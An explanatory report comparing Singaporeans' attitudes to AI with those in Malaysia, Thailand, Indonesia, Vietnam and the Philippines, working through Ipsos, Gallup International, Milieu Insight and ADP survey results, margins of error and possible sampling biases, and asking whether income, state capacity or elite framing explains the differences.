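# Singapore and its Southeast Asian neighbours on the risks of AI: public opinion, government policy and what explains the difference

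## The countries compared and the claim under test

Singapore is a city-state of six million people off the southern tip of the Malay Peninsula. It is far richer than Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines, the other Southeast Asian countries that international pollsters most often cover. Its government takes a visible part in international work on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. The polling company Ipsos has found Singaporeans less excited about AI than their neighbours.

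Those two observations suggest a simple explanation, that a richer public grows wary of a new technology and its government acts on the same worry. Whether this is true depends on what people are wary of and which countries Singapore is compared with.

### Six countries

The figures below come originally from the World Bank and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. The populations are from *East Asia & Pacific*, a compilation of World Bank data from June 2026, except Malaysia's, which is a rounded estimate. The Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld reported the incomes, and *ASEAN - Services Employment 2025* lists the shares of employment in services.

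| Country | Population (millions) | Income per head, 2024 (US$) | Share of work in services, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 6.0 | 74,750 | 86% |
| Malaysia | about 36 | 11,670 | 65% |
| Thailand | 71.7 | 7,120 | 49% |
| Indonesia | 283.5 | 4,910 | 50% |
| Vietnam | 101.0 | 4,490 | 40% |
| Philippines | 115.8 | 4,470 | 60% |

Income per head here means gross national income (GNI) per person, which is everything a country's residents earn at home and abroad divided by the number of residents. The World Bank converts it into dollars using exchange rates smoothed over time. This conversion does not correct for local prices, which are lower in the poorer countries, so the gap in living standards between Singapore and the Philippines is smaller than the nearly seventeenfold gap in income.

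The World Bank also sorts countries into four income groups, and it revises the list every July. In its *Who moves up and why* (2026), Vietnam and the Philippines rise from the lower-middle to the upper-middle group, which now includes all five neighbours. Ang (2026), in *The World Bank has elevated Vietnam and the Philippines to upper-middle-income status*, reported that the group covers 2025 incomes from $4,636 to $14,375 a head. She put Vietnam at $4,970 and the Philippines at $4,850, so both are only just above the minimum. Malaysia is near the top of the group, at 86.1% of the high-income threshold, according to *Malaysia inches closer to high income status* (2026). This makes it a useful middle case for any theory that ties opinion to income.

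Singapore is rich in income per head rather than total income. World Bank figures released by a Thai government spokesperson and published in Thairath Online's *World Bank Reports Thailands Strong Economic Base in ASEAN* (2026) put its total national income for 2025 at $501.8 billion. Vietnam's was almost the same, at $500.2 billion, although Vietnam has a hundred million people and Singapore has six million. Indonesia's total is nearly three times Singapore's.

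The share of work in services needs more care than the other columns because it combines very different jobs. Economists expect it to rise as a country grows richer and people leave farms, first for factories and then for shops and offices. *ASEAN - Agriculture Employment 2025* puts farming at between a quarter and three tenths of all work in Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam, a fifth in the Philippines, 9% in Malaysia and 0.1% in Singapore. QoG's *Employment in services*, an entry in a database of country statistics, gives modelled estimates and counts retail, restaurants, hotels and transport along with finance and business services. The category includes both a noodle seller in Manila and a bank analyst in Singapore, though today's AI can do much more of the analyst's work. Global Issues' *Asia's Economies Can Embrace Services to Boost Growth & Productivity* (2024) separates modern services,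 such as finance, information technology and outsourcing, from traditional ones, such as tourism and distribution. Modern services matter most for AI, but the table cannot show them separately.

Brunei would have made a good second test because it is small and high-income ($36,150 a head), and 78% of its workers are in services. But international pollsters rarely include it, so Singapore is the only rich country in the regional comparison.

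### The claim and its rival

The claim under test is that Singaporeans are more cautious about AI than people in the poorer countries around them, and that their government does more than neighbouring governments about the safety of frontier AI. People who make the second part of the claim usually cite two facts. Singapore has an AI safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and supports research on making them safe. It also hosted the international experts who wrote the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 report on priorities for technical AI safety research. A second edition followed in 2026.

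Either half of the claim can be true without the other. A government may work on frontier safety for diplomatic or trade reasons that have little to do with its voters' fears, and a government may do nothing about AI risks even though its public is worried about them.

In August 2026 a columnist argued nearly the opposite in The Business Times' *Wealthy nations fear AI, but Singapore embraces it*. The columnist notes that people in rich countries tend to be anxious about AI and people in poorer ones hopeful. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* explains this pattern by what each group has to gain and lose. The columnist considers Singapore an exception because it is rich and AI could do much of its work, yet its people are among the world's optimists. The main evidence is a 47-country study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which lists Singapore with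 Israel, Norway, Switzerland and Latvia among the few advanced economies where trust in AI and acceptance of it are comparatively high. The columnist attributes Singaporeans' optimism to trust in their own institutions.

The claim that Singaporeans are cautious about AI and the column's account of them as keen can both be right, because they compare Singapore with different groups. The claim compares it with its neighbours, while the column compares it with other rich countries and draws contrasts with American and French opinion. Both would hold if Singaporeans were less enthusiastic than Indonesians but more enthusiastic than Australians or Italians. The two accounts would conflict only if Singaporeans were less enthusiastic than both groups, which would contradict the column, or more enthusiastic than both, which would contradict the claim.

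Global rankings can also make the differences within Southeast Asia look small. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the Stanford institute's annual AI report, groups Singapore with Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia under a heading about Southeast Asian optimism. The evidence directly beneath that heading is weak support for it, because it concerns how many people expect AI to change their lives profoundly in the next three to five years, and someone who dreads AI could expect that as readily as someone who welcomes it.

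Comparing Singapore with its neighbours holds the region roughly constant while income varies, so it may reveal an effect of income. The comparison with other rich countries, where income is roughly constant, is better suited to examining what else is distinctive about Singapore, such as its institutions or the way its leaders talk about technology. Neither comparison fully isolates one factor. Singapore is richer than Indonesia, but it is also a single city with no countryside, and that alone could affect how people see a digital technology.

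### What "cautious" can mean

AI risk, in the broad sense, is any harm that people expect from AI, from job loss and fraud to catastrophe. Surveys measure it with different questions, so a country can look cautious on one question and relaxed on another.

The vaguest kind of concern is general unease. Ipsos asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI make them nervous, and separately whether such products make them excited. In the survey comparisons, "nervousness" and "excitement" mean the shares who agree. One person can agree with both statements, and many people have mixed views. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025, 59% of respondents worldwide said AI products offer more benefits than drawbacks, while 52% said the products make them nervous. The two shares add up to 111%, so at least 11% of respondents must have given both answers. A country with low excitement is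 therefore not necessarily very nervous, and one that scores low on both is better described as indifferent than as cautious.

One convenient summary is net excitement, the share excited minus the share nervous, in percentage points. It is a calculation from Ipsos's figures; Ipsos does not publish it. It also discards information. A country where 80% are excited and 60% nervous gets the same score, plus 20, as one where 40% are excited and 20% nervous, though the first is in a ferment about AI and the second has barely noticed it. (These numbers are invented for the illustration.)

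Fear of a particular harm is more definite than general unease, because the person can say what they expect to go wrong and often who will be hurt. They may expect their employer to replace them with AI, or a fraudster to clone their mother's voice. People can have such a fear without feeling uneasy about AI in general. A call-centre worker in Manila may enjoy using a chatbot every evening and still expect one to take her job. Others are uneasy without fearing a particular harm, such as a pensioner who finds the whole subject unsettling but has no job to lose. Even a question about job losses can be about the person's own job or about jobs across the country, and the same person may answer the two differently.

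Belief in catastrophic risk is a judgement about how likely AI is to cause harm on a very large scale, including mass death or human loss of control over AI systems. Asking people whether AI products make them nervous is a poor way to measure this belief. Someone may consider a translation app harmless but think that far more capable systems could escape human control, while someone who fears unemployment may never have thought about catastrophe.

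Work on frontier safety is largely about catastrophic risk, whereas the surveys behind the claim about Singaporean caution mostly measure unease about everyday products. Evidence that Singaporeans are nervous about AI products would therefore not show that their government is responding to them. To show that, one would want to know what Singaporeans believe about catastrophic risks and whether officials take those beliefs into account.

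Many international surveys also rely on an online panel, a pool of people recruited to answer questions over the internet. In Singapore such a panel can represent the population fairly well. In poorer countries it tends to be more urban, educated and connected than the population, and it probably reaches few of the farm workers who make up more than a quarter of Indonesia's workforce. The working lives of the Indonesians surveyed are therefore more like those of Singaporeans than the table above suggests. These respondents may also be keener on AI than Indonesians in general, which would exaggerate the difference in opinion between the two countries.

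### Three explanations and their predictions

Income, state capacity and the way leaders present AI could each account for part of the pattern. Correlation alone will not separate these explanations, because Singapore is the only rich country among the six and is also at the extreme on services and plausibly on state capacity. But the explanations make different predictions about the neighbours, other rich countries and which harms people fear.

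According to the income explanation, people in richer countries have more to lose from AI and less to gain. For example, a chatbot may give medical advice in a poor district that has no doctor, but in a rich city it may compete with doctors who already work there. If this explanation is right, unease should rise with income across the region, with Malaysia closest to Singapore, Thailand next, and the other three close together. Singaporeans should also feel much as people in other rich countries do, which the Business Times column denies. If the column is correct, income cannot be the whole explanation, though it may still explain the difference between Singapore and its neighbours.

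A narrower version of the same idea attributes worry about AI to job exposure, the share of a country's jobs whose tasks AI could automate or assist. Comparing two pairs of neighbours helps separate the effect of exposure from that of income. Vietnam and the Philippines have almost the same income per head, but services provide 60% of work in the Philippines and 40% in Vietnam, and the Philippine share includes an outsourcing industry that AI could disrupt. If exposure drives worry, Filipinos should be more afraid for their jobs than Vietnamese. Thailand and Indonesia have nearly the same share of work in services, but Thais earn about 45% more than Indonesians, so a clear difference in worry between them would favour income over exposure. Both tests are rough because services is a broad category.

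State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its policies, as distinct from how much the public trusts it. On this explanation, Singaporeans are calm about AI because they expect the state to retrain workers and police abuses competently, and the same competence allows the government to work on a difficult technical subject like frontier safety. Singaporeans should then be calmer than people in rich countries with less capable governments, and official work on frontier AI across the region should follow administrative and technical ability more closely than the size of the economy. Indonesia, with its much larger economy, is a useful test of the second prediction. But if capable government makes people calmer, Singaporeans should also be calmer than their neighbours, which is the reverse of the claim under test. State capacity could therefore explain why Singapore differs from other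 rich countries and why its government is active, but not, by itself, why its public is less enthusiastic than Indonesia's.

The remaining candidate explanation is elite framing, meaning which problem ministers, officials, experts and news media name, and what cause and remedy they give for it. If framing shapes opinion, the public's worries should resemble the official ones in content as well as in strength. People should fear scams where ministers talk mostly about scams, and be hopeful where ministers talk about growth and national competitiveness. Opinion should also change after the message does, and most among those who follow the news. Singapore is a demanding case for this explanation because its government speaks to more than one audience. If Singaporeans worry mainly about their jobs while their officials discuss loss of control at international meetings, then the official message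 about frontier AI either has not reached the public or has not persuaded them.

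## How Singapore differs from its neighbours in the Ipsos surveys

The claim that Singaporeans are less enthusiastic about AI than their neighbours rests largely on the Ipsos AI Monitor, a yearly poll. For the fifth edition, Ipsos interviewed 23,532 adults online in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026, including about 500 each in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

The Ipsos Monitor does not cover Vietnam or the Philippines. Ipsos' *Malaysian Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Adoption and Its Future Impact* (2026) lists the Asian countries in the poll as China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand. Readers therefore cannot use the Monitor to compare Filipinos with Vietnamese, the comparison that would best separate the effect of job exposure from that of income.

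Ipsos interviewed people aged 21 to 74 in Singapore and Indonesia, 20 to 74 in Thailand and 18 to 74 in Malaysia. Younger adults tend to be keener on AI, so including 18- to 20-year-olds could raise Malaysia's figures slightly. They make up perhaps one in fifteen Malaysians aged 18 to 74. Even if the share excited about AI were 20 percentage points higher among them than among older Malaysians, including them would raise the national figure by little more than one point.

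### The 2026 results

The first three columns of figures give the percentage of people who agreed that products and services using AI make them excited, make them nervous, and have more benefits than drawbacks. Net excitement is the percentage who are excited minus the percentage who are nervous.

| | Excited | Nervous | More benefits than drawbacks | Net excitement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 61 | 58 | 68 | +3 |
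| Malaysia | 71 | 53 | 70 | +18 |
| Thailand | 77 | 61 | 74 | +16 |
| Indonesia | 76 | 43 | 77 | +33 |
| 32-country average | 51 | 50 | 55 | +1 |

The average weights every country equally, regardless of population. Malaysia's figure for excitement is somewhat uncertain. It is 71% in Ipsos' regional comparison, *AI in Asia* (2026), and in the Monitor's global table, but 76% in a chart in the Malaysian press release. The table above uses 71%. With 76%, Singapore would trail Malaysia by 15 points instead of 10.

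Singaporeans are the least excited about AI of the four publics by a clear margin, but they are not unusually nervous about it. Thais (61%) are at least as nervous as Singaporeans (58%), and Malaysians are only a little less so. Only Indonesians are much less nervous (43%). Their low figure pulls the three neighbours' mean down to 52%, which makes Singapore's nervousness look more unusual than it is.

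Net excitement can mislead in the same way, because a lower score can reflect less excitement, more nervousness or both. Singapore's score is 15 points below Malaysia's, with 10 points coming from lower excitement and 5 from higher nervousness. It is 30 points below Indonesia's, split evenly between the two. It is 13 points below Thailand's because Singaporeans are 16 points less excited than Thais, even though they are also 3 points less nervous.

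Ipsos' *Thailand and AI in 2026* (2026) describes excitement and nervousness about AI as coexisting in Thailand. The shares of Thais who agreed with each statement add up to 138%, so at least 38% must have agreed with both. The equivalent minimum is 24% in Malaysia and 19% in both Singapore and Indonesia. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that people worldwide also often have both feelings, which are now almost equally common.

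Of the three questions, the one about benefits and drawbacks is the closest to an overall verdict on AI, and Singapore hardly differs from Malaysia on it (68% against 70%). Singaporeans seem to find AI about as useful as Malaysians do but to be less excited by it. This fits a result from the previous year, when 57% of Singaporeans told Ipsos (2025) that AI would improve the national economy over the next three to five years, the highest share in any of the 30 countries polled. Ipsos had suggested that excitement follows economic expectations, because the countries most excited about AI also tend to expect the most from it economically. That may hold across the world, but among these four countries Singapore has the highest economic expectations and is the least excited.

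### How much of the gap could be chance

With only 500 people surveyed in each country, some of these differences could be due to chance in who answered. The usual check is to calculate a margin of error for the difference between two countries, which is wider than the margin for a single country because both figures are uncertain.

Comparing the shares of people nervous about AI in Singapore (58%) and Malaysia (53%) starts with the standard error of each figure, the typical distance between a sample's percentage and the true one. For a share p and a sample of n people, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

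- For Singapore, √(0.58 × 0.42 / 500) = 0.0221, or 2.2 points.
- For Malaysia, √(0.53 × 0.47 / 500) = 0.0223, also 2.2 points.

The errors in two separate samples sometimes reinforce each other and sometimes cancel out, so the standard error of the gap is found by adding the squares of the two samples' standard errors and taking the square root: √(0.0221² + 0.0223²) = 0.0314, or 3.1 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the conventional 95% margin of 6.2 points. If Ipsos repeated the poll many times with fresh random samples, the measured gap would fall within 6.2 points of the true gap 95% of the time.

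The measured gap of 5 points is within the margin of error, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from Malaysians being 1 point more nervous to Singaporeans being 11 points more nervous. This is weak evidence that the two countries differ, but it doesn't prove that they are the same.

Singaporeans are very likely less excited about AI than Malaysians, though possibly not by much. In the Ipsos results, 61% of Singaporeans and 71% of Malaysians said they were excited, with standard errors of 2.2 and 2.0 points. The 10-point difference has a standard error of 3.0 points and a margin of error of 5.8, so the true gap plausibly lies between 4 and 16 points.

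The same calculation gives the following gaps for all three neighbours, with margins in brackets. A minus sign means Singapore's figure is lower.

| Singapore compared with | Excited | Nervous | More benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | −10 (±5.8) | +5 (±6.2) | −2 (±5.7) |
| Thailand | −16 (±5.6) | −3 (±6.1) | −6 (±5.6) |
| Indonesia | −15 (±5.7) | +15 (±6.1) | −9 (±5.5) |

All three gaps in excitement exceed their margins. Only one of the gaps in nervousness does, the one with Indonesia.

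These margins are slightly too narrow, because the formula assumes a simple random sample, which an online panel is not. Ipsos uses a credibility interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a margin of error, and puts it at 5.0 points for a poll of 500 people, compared with at most 4.4 under the textbook formula. If each country's figure is uncertain by 5.0 points, the margin for a difference between two countries grows to 5.0 × √2, or 7.1 points. This changes only one result, the 6-point gap with Thailand on benefits, which is now inside the margin. That result was already uncertain, because Ipsos rounds its percentages to whole numbers and the unrounded gap could be nearer 5.

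The margin of error for net excitement needs a different calculation because the same people answered both questions. It depends on how many of them agreed with both statements, and it is widest when that share is at its smallest possible value, 19% in Singapore and 24% in Malaysia. Even then, the margin for the difference between the two countries is 10.9 points, which is smaller than the measured difference of 15 points.

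### Four years of answers

A pattern that recurs every year is less likely to be due to chance than a single result, but this comparison can go back only to 2023. Ipsos ran its first Monitor in 28 countries in November and December 2021 and published it as *Global Opinions and Expectations about AI* (2022). That report lists Malaysia, but not Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia, among the countries whose samples are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Ipsos puts all four in that category in later years, so it probably had not polled the other three in 2021.

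The largest change in world opinion came straight afterwards. In *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries' level of economic development* (2022), Ipsos reported that four in ten adults were nervous about AI products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the middle of 2023 the share had risen by 12 points, with increases in every country polled both times (Ipsos, 2024). We cannot tell from the Monitor whether Singaporeans were already warier than Indonesians before ChatGPT.

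Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous*, the second wave in the series, covered 31 countries in May and June 2023. The age ranges in these four countries were the same as in 2026. Each cell below gives the percentages of people who were excited, who were nervous, and who saw more benefits than drawbacks, in that order.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 65 / 53 / 64 | 64 / 56 / 66 | 67 / 58 / 73 | 61 / 58 / 68 |
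| Malaysia | 74 / 55 / 69 | 68 / 50 / 63 | 77 / 55 / 70 | 71 / 53 / 70 |
| Thailand | 80 / 57 / 74 | 76 / 52 / 77 | 79 / 58 / 78 | 77 / 61 / 74 |
| Indonesia | 75 / 48 / 78 | 76 / 48 / 80 | 80 / 43 / 85 | 76 / 43 / 77 |
| Average of all countries | 54 / 52 / 54 | 53 / 50 / 55 | 52 / 53 / 56 | 51 / 50 / 55 |

Singapore had the lowest excitement of the four countries in every year. Its gap with Malaysia was 9 points in 2023, 4 in 2024, and 10 in both 2025 and 2026. The 2024 gap alone is within the margin of error, but the four-year average is 8 points, and pooling the four samples of about 500 people per country reduces the margin of error to 2.9 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

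Nervousness follows no such regular pattern. In 2023 Singaporeans were less nervous than both Malaysians and Thais. A year later they were the most nervous of the four, and in 2025 they tied with the Thais at 58%. ISCA's *Attitude Toward AI Use*, a review of several AI surveys by Singapore's professional body for accountants, notes that Singapore's figure stayed at 58% in 2026, when the global average fell from 53% to 50%. Averaged over four years, Singaporeans are 3.0 points more nervous than Malaysians, but the margin of error is 3.1 points, so even four years of data don't establish a difference. On the same average, Singaporeans are less nervous than Thais by under a point.

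Indonesia is again the exception, and its gap with Singapore has grown. The share of people who are nervous was 5 points higher in Singapore than in Indonesia in 2023, 8 points higher in 2024 and 15 points higher in each of the last two years. Singapore's share rose by 5 points and Indonesia's fell by 5, and either change alone could be sampling error. The 10-point growth in the gap just exceeds its margin of error of 8.7 points, but anyone who searches a table of 60 numbers for the most striking change should expect to find one of that size by chance now and then.

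On benefits, Malaysia was 5 points ahead of Singapore in 2023, Singapore was 3 points ahead in 2024 and 2025, and Malaysia is now 2 points ahead. On average, the two countries are about level over the four years.

Singapore's net excitement about AI fell from +12 in 2023 to +3 in 2026, mostly because excitement dropped 6 points between 2025 and 2026. Over that same year, excitement also fell by 6 points in Malaysia, 4 in Indonesia and 2 in Thailand, so the cause was probably not unique to Singapore.

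### Who answers an online poll

Repeating a poll reduces random error but not a bias that recurs every year. If Ipsos reaches an unrepresentative sample of Indonesians each spring, four polls will be wrong in the same direction, and their consistent results will look more trustworthy than they are.

In its 2025 methodology, Ipsos considers its samples in Japan, South Korea, Australia, the United States and most of Europe representative of adults under 75. It says the samples in a second group, which includes all four Southeast Asian countries, are more urban, more educated or more affluent than the population, and advises readers to treat the results as the views of the more "connected" segment. The 2026 Malaysian press release describes its 500 respondents as a representative sample of Malaysian adults, but the global methodology is the safer guide.

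Singapore belongs to the second group even though it is entirely urban and almost everyone there is online. Its sample can still be better educated or better off than the average Singaporean. Ipsos weights each country's answers to match the census, which corrects for problems such as having too many young respondents. But weighting cannot supply the opinions of people the panel never reaches, or remove a difference between people who join survey panels and otherwise similar people who do not.

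The panels probably overstate excitement about AI in all four countries. In the 2023 wave, Ipsos found that younger and highly educated adults were more optimistic about AI than older adults and those without a college education. The overstatement is probably larger in Indonesia than in Singapore, because connected people are a much smaller part of the Indonesian population.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the panel represents 60% of Indonesian adults and that 76% of them are excited, as Ipsos found. If only half of the other 40% are excited, the national figure is 0.6 × 76 + 0.4 × 50, or about 66%, and the gap with Singapore shrinks from 15 points to 5. The gap would disappear if only about 38% of the people outside the panel's reach were excited, half the share among the rest. That is a big difference within one country, but not an absurd one between office workers in Jakarta and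 rice farmers.

Panel bias is a less likely explanation for Malaysia's higher figure. Malaysia is richer and more urban, so the panel probably misses fewer people. If it misses a fifth of Malaysian adults, the national figure would fall to Singapore's 61% only if no more than 21% of those missed were excited. Both calculations assume that Singapore's figure is accurate. If Singapore's panel also overstates excitement about AI, the neighbours' panels would have to be even more biased to explain the gap.

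Pollsters can get a more representative sample by interviewing people who are not on an online panel. Pew Research Center interviewed a nationally representative sample of Indonesians face to face for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). In India, Ipsos conducted about 1,800 of its 2,200 interviews in person in 2025, but it polls Southeast Asians online. Online samples can also be made more representative. *Navigating Public Opinion on AI in Singapore* (2025), from RSIS, a graduate school of international affairs in Singapore, used an online sample of residents aged 21 and above designed to match the country's demographic profile as closely as possible.

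Ipsos found that a country's median age does not account for most of the variation in excitement and nervousness about AI across the 30 countries it surveyed. Singapore has an older population than its neighbours, however, so age could still explain part of the difference within Southeast Asia.

### The habit of agreeing

The Monitor asks people how far they agree with a set of statements. Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and it is more common in some countries than in others. If Malaysians, Thais and Indonesians agree more readily than Singaporeans, they will look more excited about AI even if they feel the same.

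People who agree with every survey statement make a country look more nervous about AI as well as more excited, so the effect of acquiescence can be tested. If a share *a* of respondents agree with everything, and a proportion *p* of the rest are sincerely excited, the poll will record a + (1 − a)p. The poll recorded 71% as excited in Malaysia and 61% in Singapore. If no Singaporeans agree with everything, sincere excitement would be the same in both countries only if *a* were about 26% in Malaysia. But those Malaysians would also have agreed that AI makes them nervous. Removing them lowers Malaysian nervousness from 53% to 37%, far below Singapore's 58%. Acquiescence could therefore explain the difference in excitement only if the two countries differed much more in sincere nervousness than the poll shows.

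The result for Indonesia is implausible. About 38% of Indonesians would have to agree with every statement, and only 7% of the others would be nervous about AI. But Indonesians are willing to reject statements, as in 2025, when 52% disagreed that AI products make them nervous.

The same reasoning applies to net excitement. People who agree with everything add equally to both shares and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. Their answers pull the net score towards zero, so this habit cannot explain the high net scores in Malaysia and Indonesia.

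Singaporeans also don't seem unusually reluctant to agree with survey statements. In 2025, 83% of them agreed that companies should disclose when a product uses AI, the same share as in Thailand and slightly more than in Malaysia (80%). They were also more likely than people in any other country polled to agree that they trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. This check is imperfect because both answers may be sincere, but it makes a general reluctance to agree an unlikely cause of their low excitement about AI.

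Some respondents may also agree with pleasant statements and reject unpleasant ones out of politeness, which would raise excitement and lower nervousness at the same time. This does not fit Thailand, where six in ten people say they are nervous. It also fits Malaysia poorly, because Malaysians did not rate AI's benefits more highly than Singaporeans did, as politeness would predict. It does fit Indonesia, which combines high excitement and low nervousness with the most favourable view of AI's benefits. Politeness may therefore explain part of the gap between Singapore and Indonesia, the only neighbour that is clearly less nervous.

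## What other surveys show about jobs, general harm and catastrophe

Ipsos asks people how AI products make them feel, but not what harms they expect. When other pollsters have asked about particular harms, the countries have ranked in a different order. Filipinos, whom Ipsos does not poll, are among the most worried people in the world about losing their jobs to AI. Singaporeans also seem uneasy about their jobs, though the evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest.

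### Fear of losing one's job

Gallup International, an association of polling firms unrelated to the American company Gallup, asked people in 61 countries whether they worried that AI could replace their own job. Its members interviewed 60,458 adults between October 2025 and January 2026. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* reports that 36% were worried, 46% were not, and 14% were outside the workforce. Gallup International calculates a net score for each country by subtracting the percentage who were not worried from the percentage who were. The worldwide score was −9.

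The four Southeast Asian scores in The Star's *South-East Asians are very worried about AI* are +61 for the Philippines, +36 for Indonesia, +9 for Malaysia and +2 for Thailand. The Philippine score was the highest of any country in the survey.

A net score is the share of people worried minus the share not worried, so it doesn't show how large either group was. In the Philippines, between 61% and about 80% of people must have been worried, since the two groups can't total more than 100%. Thailand's +2 could mean that opinion was almost evenly split or that few people gave either answer. In Pakistan, 13% were worried and 10% were not, while 52% had no paid work, so a score near zero can also mean that few respondents have jobs. The interviews took place online in 37 countries, in person in 13 and by telephone in 11, which could account for some of the differences between countries.

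Gallup International probably did not poll Singapore. The Star gives a regional score of +27, which is the average of the four scores above, (61 + 36 + 9 + 2) / 4. Weighting them by population would give about +35, so the regional score is evidently a simple average. If Singapore had been a fifth country, it would have needed a score between about +25 and +29 for the average still to round to +27. That would be very odd for a rich country in this survey, as high-income economies averaged −20, Japan scored −23 and Australia −21. Vietnam was probably missing too. If both countries were included and Singapore scored −20, Vietnam would need a score above +70, higher than the Philippines' record.

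Two surveys that included Singapore do not support the guess that Singaporeans are less worried than their neighbours. That guess is based on the income pattern in the survey that did not include Singapore (+7 in low-income economies, 0 in middle-income ones and −20 in high-income ones).

Milieu Insight (2026), a Singapore survey company, asked 500 workers in each of the six countries about their concerns over AI. Job loss worried 42% in the Philippines, 39% in Singapore, 34% in Indonesia, 33% in both Malaysia and Thailand, and 24% in Vietnam. Human Resources Online's *Over-dependence on AI ranks as the top concern across Southeast Asian markets* dates the fieldwork to 2–10 February 2026 and describes the respondents as working professionals, so the sample leaves out most farmers and casual labourers. Respondents could evidently name more than one concern, because the shares for the top three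 add up to 127%.

With 500 people per country, the margin of error for a gap between two countries is about 6 points. Singaporeans are about as worried as Filipinos and clearly more worried than Vietnamese. They may be slightly more worried than Indonesians, Malaysians and Thais, but those gaps are only 5 or 6 points. The widest gap, 18 points, is between Filipinos and Vietnamese, who have similar incomes. That fits the idea that the kind of work people do matters more than their income.

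Job loss was not the most common concern in any of the six countries; more workers named becoming too dependent on AI. Singapore ranked near the top for concern about job loss, but it tied with Malaysia for the lowest share worried about dependence, at 49%. Indonesia had the highest, at 61%. Indonesians are the least nervous about AI products in the Ipsos Monitor, but they are the most likely to worry that AI will weaken their own judgement.

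Filipinos worry most about their jobs in both the Milieu Insight and Gallup International surveys, but the results for Indonesia and Thailand differ. The two countries are 34 points apart in Gallup International's net scores and 1 point apart in Milieu Insight's survey. One likely reason is that Milieu Insight surveyed professionals, who are more alike across the two countries than the general populations are. The questions also differ. A person can worry a little about being replaced and still leave job loss off a list of concerns, which may be why at least 61% of Filipinos were worried in one survey and only 42% named job loss in the other.

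### The survey that found Singapore's workers sceptical

*Vietnam workers keenest on AI in South-east Asia* (See, 2026), a Business Times article from June 2026, described Singapore's employees as among the most sceptical in the region. It reported a survey by ADP, an American payroll and human resources company. According to ADP's *Almost One in Four Singapore Workers Use AI Nearly Daily* (2026), the sample was over 39,000 workers drawn at random within age and gender groups, an average of about 1,100 in each of 36 markets. They answered between 21 July and 4 August 2025, almost a year before the article appeared.

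ADP's survey covered all the countries compared here except Malaysia. The Business Times reported the regional figures in the Chinese version of its story, *调查：越南员工对人工智能热情最高 新加坡员工最持怀疑态度*. In Singapore, 15% of workers strongly agreed that AI would have a positive effect on their job responsibilities over the next year, compared with 19% in the Philippines, 23% in Thailand and Indonesia, and 29% in Vietnam. Workers in Singapore were also the least likely to strongly agree that their jobs were safe, at 15%, compared with 18% in Vietnam, 20% in Indonesia, 23% in the Philippines and 24% in Thailand. If each sample had about 1,000 people, the margin of error for these gaps is a little over 3 points, so on job security Singapore is below Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand but not clearly below Vietnam.

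The Business Times presented the job security result as a finding about AI, but workers in ADP's *Only 22% of Workers Globally Feel Their Jobs Are Safe from Elimination* (2026) were responding to the statement that their job is "safe from elimination", which does not mention AI. A worker who expects a recession, a merger or a move to cheaper labour abroad would have as much reason to disagree as one who expects to be replaced by AI.

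Workers who do not strongly agree that their jobs are safe are also not necessarily afraid of losing them. ADP Research's previous report, *People at Work 2025* (2025), measured fear more directly, with the statement "I am scared that my job will be replaced by AI." Worldwide, 10% strongly agreed and another 21% agreed, while 44% disagreed or strongly disagreed. In the newer survey, 78% of workers worldwide did not strongly agree that their jobs were safe. Unless fear rose enormously in a year, many of them were unsure rather than afraid.

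Singaporeans may also be reluctant to choose the strongest answer on a scale. People Matters' *AI anxiety grips Singapore workforce as only 15% feel jobs are safe* reports that only South Korea, Taiwan and Japan had less confident workers in the Asia-Pacific region, and survey researchers have often found that people in East Asia avoid the ends of a scale. Singaporeans were also the least likely of the five Southeast Asian publics to strongly agree with a statement unrelated to AI, that their employer invested in the skills they needed (13%, against 21% to 25% elsewhere). They agree with Ipsos's statements about as readily as their neighbours do, but Ipsos counts mild as well as strong agreement. Without ADP's figures for mild agreement, it is hard to tell how much of Singapore's low score reflects pessimism rather than reluctance to choose the strongest answer.

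The mix of jobs does not explain Singapore's low score. Knowledge workers in Singapore are about twice as likely to feel secure as people who do repetitive tasks (21% against 10%), and Singapore presumably has a higher share of them than its neighbours, which should raise its average. But Singapore is behind within each group. 31% of knowledge workers in Thailand and 30% in the Philippines feel secure. Among people who do repetitive tasks, 12% to 18% feel secure in the other four countries.

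Feeling secure at work and being keen on AI may be separate things. ADP found that 22% of 18- to 26-year-olds in Singapore were confident of keeping their jobs, the highest share of any age group there. Wong (2026), in *Singapore Gen Zs least keen on AI compared with peers across Asia*, reported for the Singaporean broadcaster CNA that people of about that age were less keen on AI than their counterparts in other Asian markets, even though most thought it good for their careers. These results don't contradict each other, because the first compares young Singaporeans with older ones and the second compares them with young people abroad.

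### The three job surveys side by side

The table gives percentages, except for Gallup International's net scores. A higher number means more worry in the first two columns and less worry in the last two.

| | Net worry about own job (Gallup International, 2025–26) | Named job loss as a concern (Milieu Insight, 2026) | Strongly agreed own job was safe (ADP, 2025) | Strongly agreed AI would help own job (ADP, 2025) |
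|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | +61 | 42 | 23 | 19 |
| Singapore | – | 39 | 15 | 15 |
| Indonesia | +36 | 34 | 20 | 23 |
| Malaysia | +9 | 33 | – | – |
| Thailand | +2 | 33 | 24 | 23 |
| Vietnam | – | 24 | 18 | 29 |

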